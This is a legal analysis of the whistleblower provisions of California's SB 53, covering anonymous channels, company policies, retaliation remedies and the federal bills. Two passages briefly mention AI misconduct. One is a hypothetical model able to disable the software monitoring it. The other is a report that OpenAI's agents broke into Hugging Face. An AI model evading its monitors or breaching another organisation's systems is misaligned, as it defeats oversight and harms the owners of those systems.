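The Office of Emergency Services is not on the act's list of protected recipients, although companies must send it their reports of critical safety incidents. An employee can still report a violation to it, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. If she wants to report a danger that breaks no law, she should go to the Attorney General, whose whistleblower hotline is open to covered employees under the act. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority, so her warning could still reach the Office of Emergency Services.

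Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, which created the hotline, requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but not afterward. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore not quite right that these outside channels, including the hotline, carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality.

Ganz and Koch report that every respondent in an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They suggest that American insiders might turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened its own whistleblowing channel. But SB 53 would not protect a report to the AI Office, because it is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority.

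The act also does not protect an employee who goes public, even when the danger is imminent and every other route has failed. OpenAI's main policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. According to the policy's European appendix, however, European law may protect public disclosure if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if a report to the authorities would invite retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin may therefore have legal protection for going public that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

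### How an anonymous report travels

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer finds signs that a model can switch off the software that monitors it, and her manager tells her to drop the matter. The company must offer a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. To use it, she only has to believe in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the TFAIA.

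The employee submits her report anonymously, perhaps through a website that an outside firm runs. The company must update her every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response, so the system has to carry messages both ways without revealing who she is. The act sets no deadline for the investigation and does not require the company to fix what it finds.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, so a concern reaches them even if a manager dismissed it. If an employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, but this exception does not forbid anyone from telling them.

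The act also doesn't define what makes an internal process for anonymous reports "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company could let its own lawyers run the process, though their duty is to the company, or give it to an executive whom a report might accuse. Either choice could deter employees from using it.

Even if an anonymous channel is well built, the contents of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only three people saw the test results it describes, the company can guess which of them wrote it, and the act does not expressly forbid the company from trying. Guessing is easier if the company opens the channel only to covered employees, as the act allows, and harder if it lets everyone use the channel, because more people could have written the report.

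If the company identifies the evaluator, the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a danger or a violation. The act requires only good faith to use the channel, so someone may properly report an honest hunch and still have no claim under the chapter if the company punishes her for it.

The ban on retaliation may have a further gap, because it does not list the anonymous channel as a recipient. If a compliance officer reads the evaluator's report of a danger, the company could argue that the officer is neither her superior nor a covered employee. A court should reject that argument, since it would leave employees unprotected when they use a channel that the act requires. The problem does not arise for reports of violations, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any employee with authority to investigate.

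Many insiders already distrust such channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know or understand their company's system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder, and one said that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training.

The group also cites SEC figures showing that three quarters of those who received the agency's whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The 95% figure does not show how often internal reports lead to retaliation. Most whistleblowers report internally first, and a company can hardly punish a confidential report to the government that it knows nothing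 about.

### What the companies have built

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. The new version applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors. They can report anonymously, orally or in writing, through its Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Even if that is true, the details in a report could still identify the person who made it.

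OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. For misconduct, which includes violations of AI law, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to compliance staff and experts, who may pass it up to a committee of the board. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation, and OpenAI promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when it is over. A warning about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would therefore be handled as a safety concern, for which the policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

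AIWI had judged OpenAI's earlier policy against the EU's whistleblowing directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the criticism.

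The group also listed four measures that it said SB 53 requires but that it could not find in the policy: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The act does require the first three, but leaving them out of the policy would not prove a violation, because a company does not have to promise them in a published document. The act does not require the separate route. It only excludes an accused leader from the quarterly reports.

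Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead. This exception does little to help someone with a concern about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because Kaplan co-founded Anthropic with him and the president, Daniela Amodei, is his sister.

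Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it uses technical measures to protect anonymous reporters and promises confidentiality to people who give their names. The March 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2023). These changes may have eased the problem of conflicts. But SB 53 requires more than a channel for breaches of one policy, so Anthropic's compliance also depends on the rules it applies to other reports.

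Less is public about Google, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation and covers its extended workforce, but its more detailed policies are internal. Meta's code links to a reporting line but refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot retrieve. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". In late 2025, xAI said that the policy explicitly covered only violations of law. If its anonymous channel is still limited to such violations, it falls short of SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to also accept reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law.

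The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies out of ten on 29 criteria, in five groups:

| Criteria | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
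| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

These scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision, and they rest partly on what the companies said about themselves. OpenAI got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, although its survey answer mentioned only government agencies. Google scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, although it said that it does so. AIWI also cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The small differences among the top three companies therefore mean little, but the gap between them and xAI is too wide to dismiss in the same way.

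AIWI rates how much companies disclose, not how good their systems are. At Level 0, a company discloses little beyond the fact that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including whom it protects and how the company investigates reports. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many people later left the company after reporting. In December 2025, four of the six companies AIWI tracks (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral) had not published their policies, and none of the six had reached Level 2. Anthropic had promised internal and external reviews of how well it follows its policy, but had not promised to publish the results.

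Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

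## Retaliation claims, state enforcement and the federal bills

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that the company released a model without running an evaluation that its frontier AI framework requires. She tells the Attorney General, and three weeks later the company fires her. Because she reported a violation of the TFAIA, she doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

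### Proving why the company fired her

Section 1107.1(g) of the California Legislature's final text splits the burden of proof. The evaluator must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning that it more likely than not played some part, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report. California courts take "clear and convincing" to mean highly probable.

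The subdivision contains a drafting error. Its test is whether an activity "proscribed by this section" contributed to the dismissal, but the section proscribes retaliation, not reporting. The wording comes from section 1102.6, which sets the burden of proof for claims under section 1102.5, and courts applying section 1102.6 take it to mean the employee's report. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees who sue under section 1102.5 need not prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. A court would very probably apply the same rule to SB 53.

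The company could well meet its burden of proof if it had warned the evaluator about her work for a year and scheduled her dismissal before she contacted the Attorney General. It would have much more trouble if her reviews had been good until the week it learned of her report.

An employee who reported a skipped evaluation through the confidential hotline may struggle to prove that the company knew about her report. If she first raised the problem with her manager, she can rely on that conversation as evidence that the company knew.

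The timing of the evaluator's dismissal helps her because a 2023 California law, SB 497, created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act. The employer can rebut the presumption, but it would spare her much of the work of linking her dismissal to her report. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend copying the presumption into federal law.

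The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports under Chapter 5, which includes section 1102.5. SB 53's rules are in Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not list. The evaluator can still use the presumption because she reported a violation and section 1102.5 protects her too. A colleague who reported a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of law probably could not.

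### Getting her job back before trial

A lawsuit can take years, so section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime. The act provides for "appropriate" relief and does not mention reinstatement, but reinstatement is the obvious relief for someone who has lost her job.

The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. This test is easier to meet than the usual one, in which a California court weighs the chance of success at trial against the harm to each side. The act is not wholly consistent, though, because the same subdivision also lets the court grant temporary relief as it "deems just and proper". In deciding, the court has to consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. That weakens a standard objection to temporary relief, that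 money can make up for the harm later, because paying the evaluator in three years would do little to reassure colleagues who are deciding now whether to report something.

An appeal normally suspends a California injunction that requires someone to act, such as an order to rehire an employee. Section 1107.1(i) makes an exception, so the employee could return to work while the company appealed. The company could still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

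Speed matters most to employees on visas. Gitau and colleagues point out that many people at frontier AI companies can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. Workers on H-1B visas, the most common kind, generally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A court could issue a temporary order in time to help, but almost certainly not a final judgment.

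### Damages, penalties and fees

The chapter lists no damages, but it implies that employees can sue, and it preserves their remedies under all other state laws. Under section 1102.5, the evaluator can seek lost pay and benefits and compensation for emotional distress. She can also bring a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, which allows punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

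A covered employee who reported a danger that involved no violation of law can't use section 1102.5. She would have to argue that section 1107.1 implies a right to damages, or that it establishes a public policy that supports a common-law claim. The public-policy argument looks strong, since the legislature has expressly barred companies from punishing people for such reports.

Lost equity may be the largest part of the claim and the hardest to recover. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Courts have awarded lost equity in employment disputes, but they have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The evaluator can still claim them as damages, but she can't count on recovering shares that would have vested after her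 dismissal.

If an employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. Because the court can also decline, it is harder for her to find a lawyer who will take the case without payment in advance. The chapter does not let a company recover its own fees if she loses.

Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, awarded to the employee. The Institute for Law & AI calls the amount meagre and doubts that it would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The penalty is also narrower than the institute suggests. It applies only to violations of section 1102.5, so the evaluator could claim it but a colleague protected only by section 1107.1 could not. Section 1103 makes retaliation a misdemeanour only when it violates Chapter 5. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from a California legal publisher,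 warns developers that retaliation can bring the consequences in section 1102.5, but this is true only if the employee reported a violation of law, rather than a danger alone.

Some law-firm summaries give the impression that retaliation under SB 53 can cost a company $1 million. Section 22757.15 sets that maximum for violations of the TFAIA, and retaliation is not among them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that:

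- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The evaluator's employer can therefore face this penalty for skipping the evaluation, but not for firing the person who reported it. A smaller frontier developer cannot face it even for lying about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could still sue over the dismissal under California's unfair-competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice.

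### Arbitration and deadlines

SB 53 does not mention arbitration. If the evaluator's contract requires private arbitration of employment disputes, she will probably have to arbitrate her claim, because federal law overrides most state limits on arbitration agreements. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from making such agreements a condition of employment.

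California courts require that arbitrators be able to award the same remedies as a court. But hearings are usually private, so an employee's colleagues might never learn that she had won. She could still ask a court for a temporary order, but she would ordinarily have to show that the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to be useful. It is unclear how that requirement fits with SB 53's easier test for temporary orders.

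SB 53's whistleblower chapter sets no time limit for suing, so California's general limits apply. An employee would most likely have three years to sue under section 1107.1 or 1102.5, two years for the common-law claim and one year for the $10,000 penalty. She could also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year, but doesn't have to before suing. The chapter refers to administrative proceedings and review of the commissioner's citations, which suggests the legislature expected the commissioner to handle these cases.

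### What the state does with her report

The Attorney General can seek a penalty for the skipped evaluation whether or not the evaluator sues over her dismissal. But the act does not require the office to investigate her report, set a deadline or tell her the result. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

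The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. The act's list does not include the risk of exposing the employee.

SB 53 exempts her report from public records requests only because she is a covered employee. If an engineer outside the covered group reported the same skipped evaluation under section 1102.5, the office would need another ground for withholding that report, such as the exemption for investigative files.

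From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It must omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The yearly report should give the first official indication of how many people use the chapter, but it need not include the number of reports from other employees or the number of people who suffered retaliation.

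### No known cases so far

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, administrative complaint or enforcement action under section 1107.1 had become public. The Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws. The absence of cases is weak evidence that companies are obeying the chapter, because it had been in force for only eleven months and an employee who settled or went to arbitration would probably leave no public record. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) also treats California as just beginning to implement SB 53.

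### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate sent it to committee the same day, and it had gone no further by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It uses the same contributing-factor test as SB 53 but differs in most other respects:

| | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
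|---|---|---|
| People protected | Covered employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Violations | Breaches of the TFAIA | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
| Compensation | Not specified | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages |
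| Injunction during the case | Yes | No |
| Arbitration agreements signed before a dispute | Not addressed | Not enforceable |
| Time limit | Not specified | Six years from the retaliation or three from discovering the key facts, whichever is later, up to ten years |

The federal bill might not protect the evaluator. Her employer broke a California law, and the bill's protection for reporting violations covers only federal law. She also told the state's Attorney General, whom the bill does not list as a recipient. She would have a better claim if she had told a member of Congress that skipping the evaluation left the public in substantial danger. She would not have to show a risk of catastrophic harm, so Sayidali and colleagues are right that the federal standard for dangers is broader. But their comparison leaves out SB 53's protection for reports of TFAIA violations, which need not involve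 any danger.

The bill's protection for reports of danger refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues warn that a whistleblower might therefore have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The evaluator's employer could say that it ran a different test after the release, and she would then have to argue that this was not enough. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase.

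They also want it to add injunctions, explicit protection for equity and a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be up to $200 million, compared with the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, although the original bill already covers them.

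The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate version had passed only the armed services committee when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and there is no sign that either chamber has adopted the whistleblower amendment.

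### The Great American AI Act and preemption

Congress could also weaken SB 53 by passing a federal law that overrides (preempts) it. SB 53 expressly gives way to such a law. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal AI standard in place of fifty state ones, and the next month he issued an executive order to promote it. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and WLF (2026) argues that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

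On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois to be among the laws most affected. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" these three laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting them.

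The draft would preserve common-law remedies and laws that apply generally, including workplace protections. Section 1102.5 clearly qualifies because it covers every industry. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less certain to qualify. It regulates how companies treat their staff rather than how they develop models, but it applies only to companies that develop the most powerful models.

The evaluator would keep most of her protection if the chapter no longer applied, because the draft would make following a framework a federal duty and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. A colleague who warned of a danger that broke no law would be much worse off. The draft's own whistleblower section covers only reports of violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also lacks SB 53's requirements for an anonymous channel and a notice of rights. For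 this colleague, the draft would remove the protection that California added in 2025, although Trahan's office says it would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national standards.

A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but rejects any deal that would pass it in exchange for preempting state AI laws. The signatories argue that whistleblowers could not expect enforcement if the conduct they reported no longer broke a law. This objection is strong against a simple ban on state AI laws but weaker against the Great American AI Act, which would create federal duties in their place. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

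The full act was still a draft in August, and there is no sign that anyone has formally introduced it since. In July, House members introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

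None of the reported requests concerns whistleblowers, but new duties under the TFAIA would give employees more violations to report. The two OpenAI employees complained to executives about the lack of such monitoring before the attack. If the law had already required it, they could have reported a violation, whatever their jobs. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, and there is no sign that the legislature adopted the changes.
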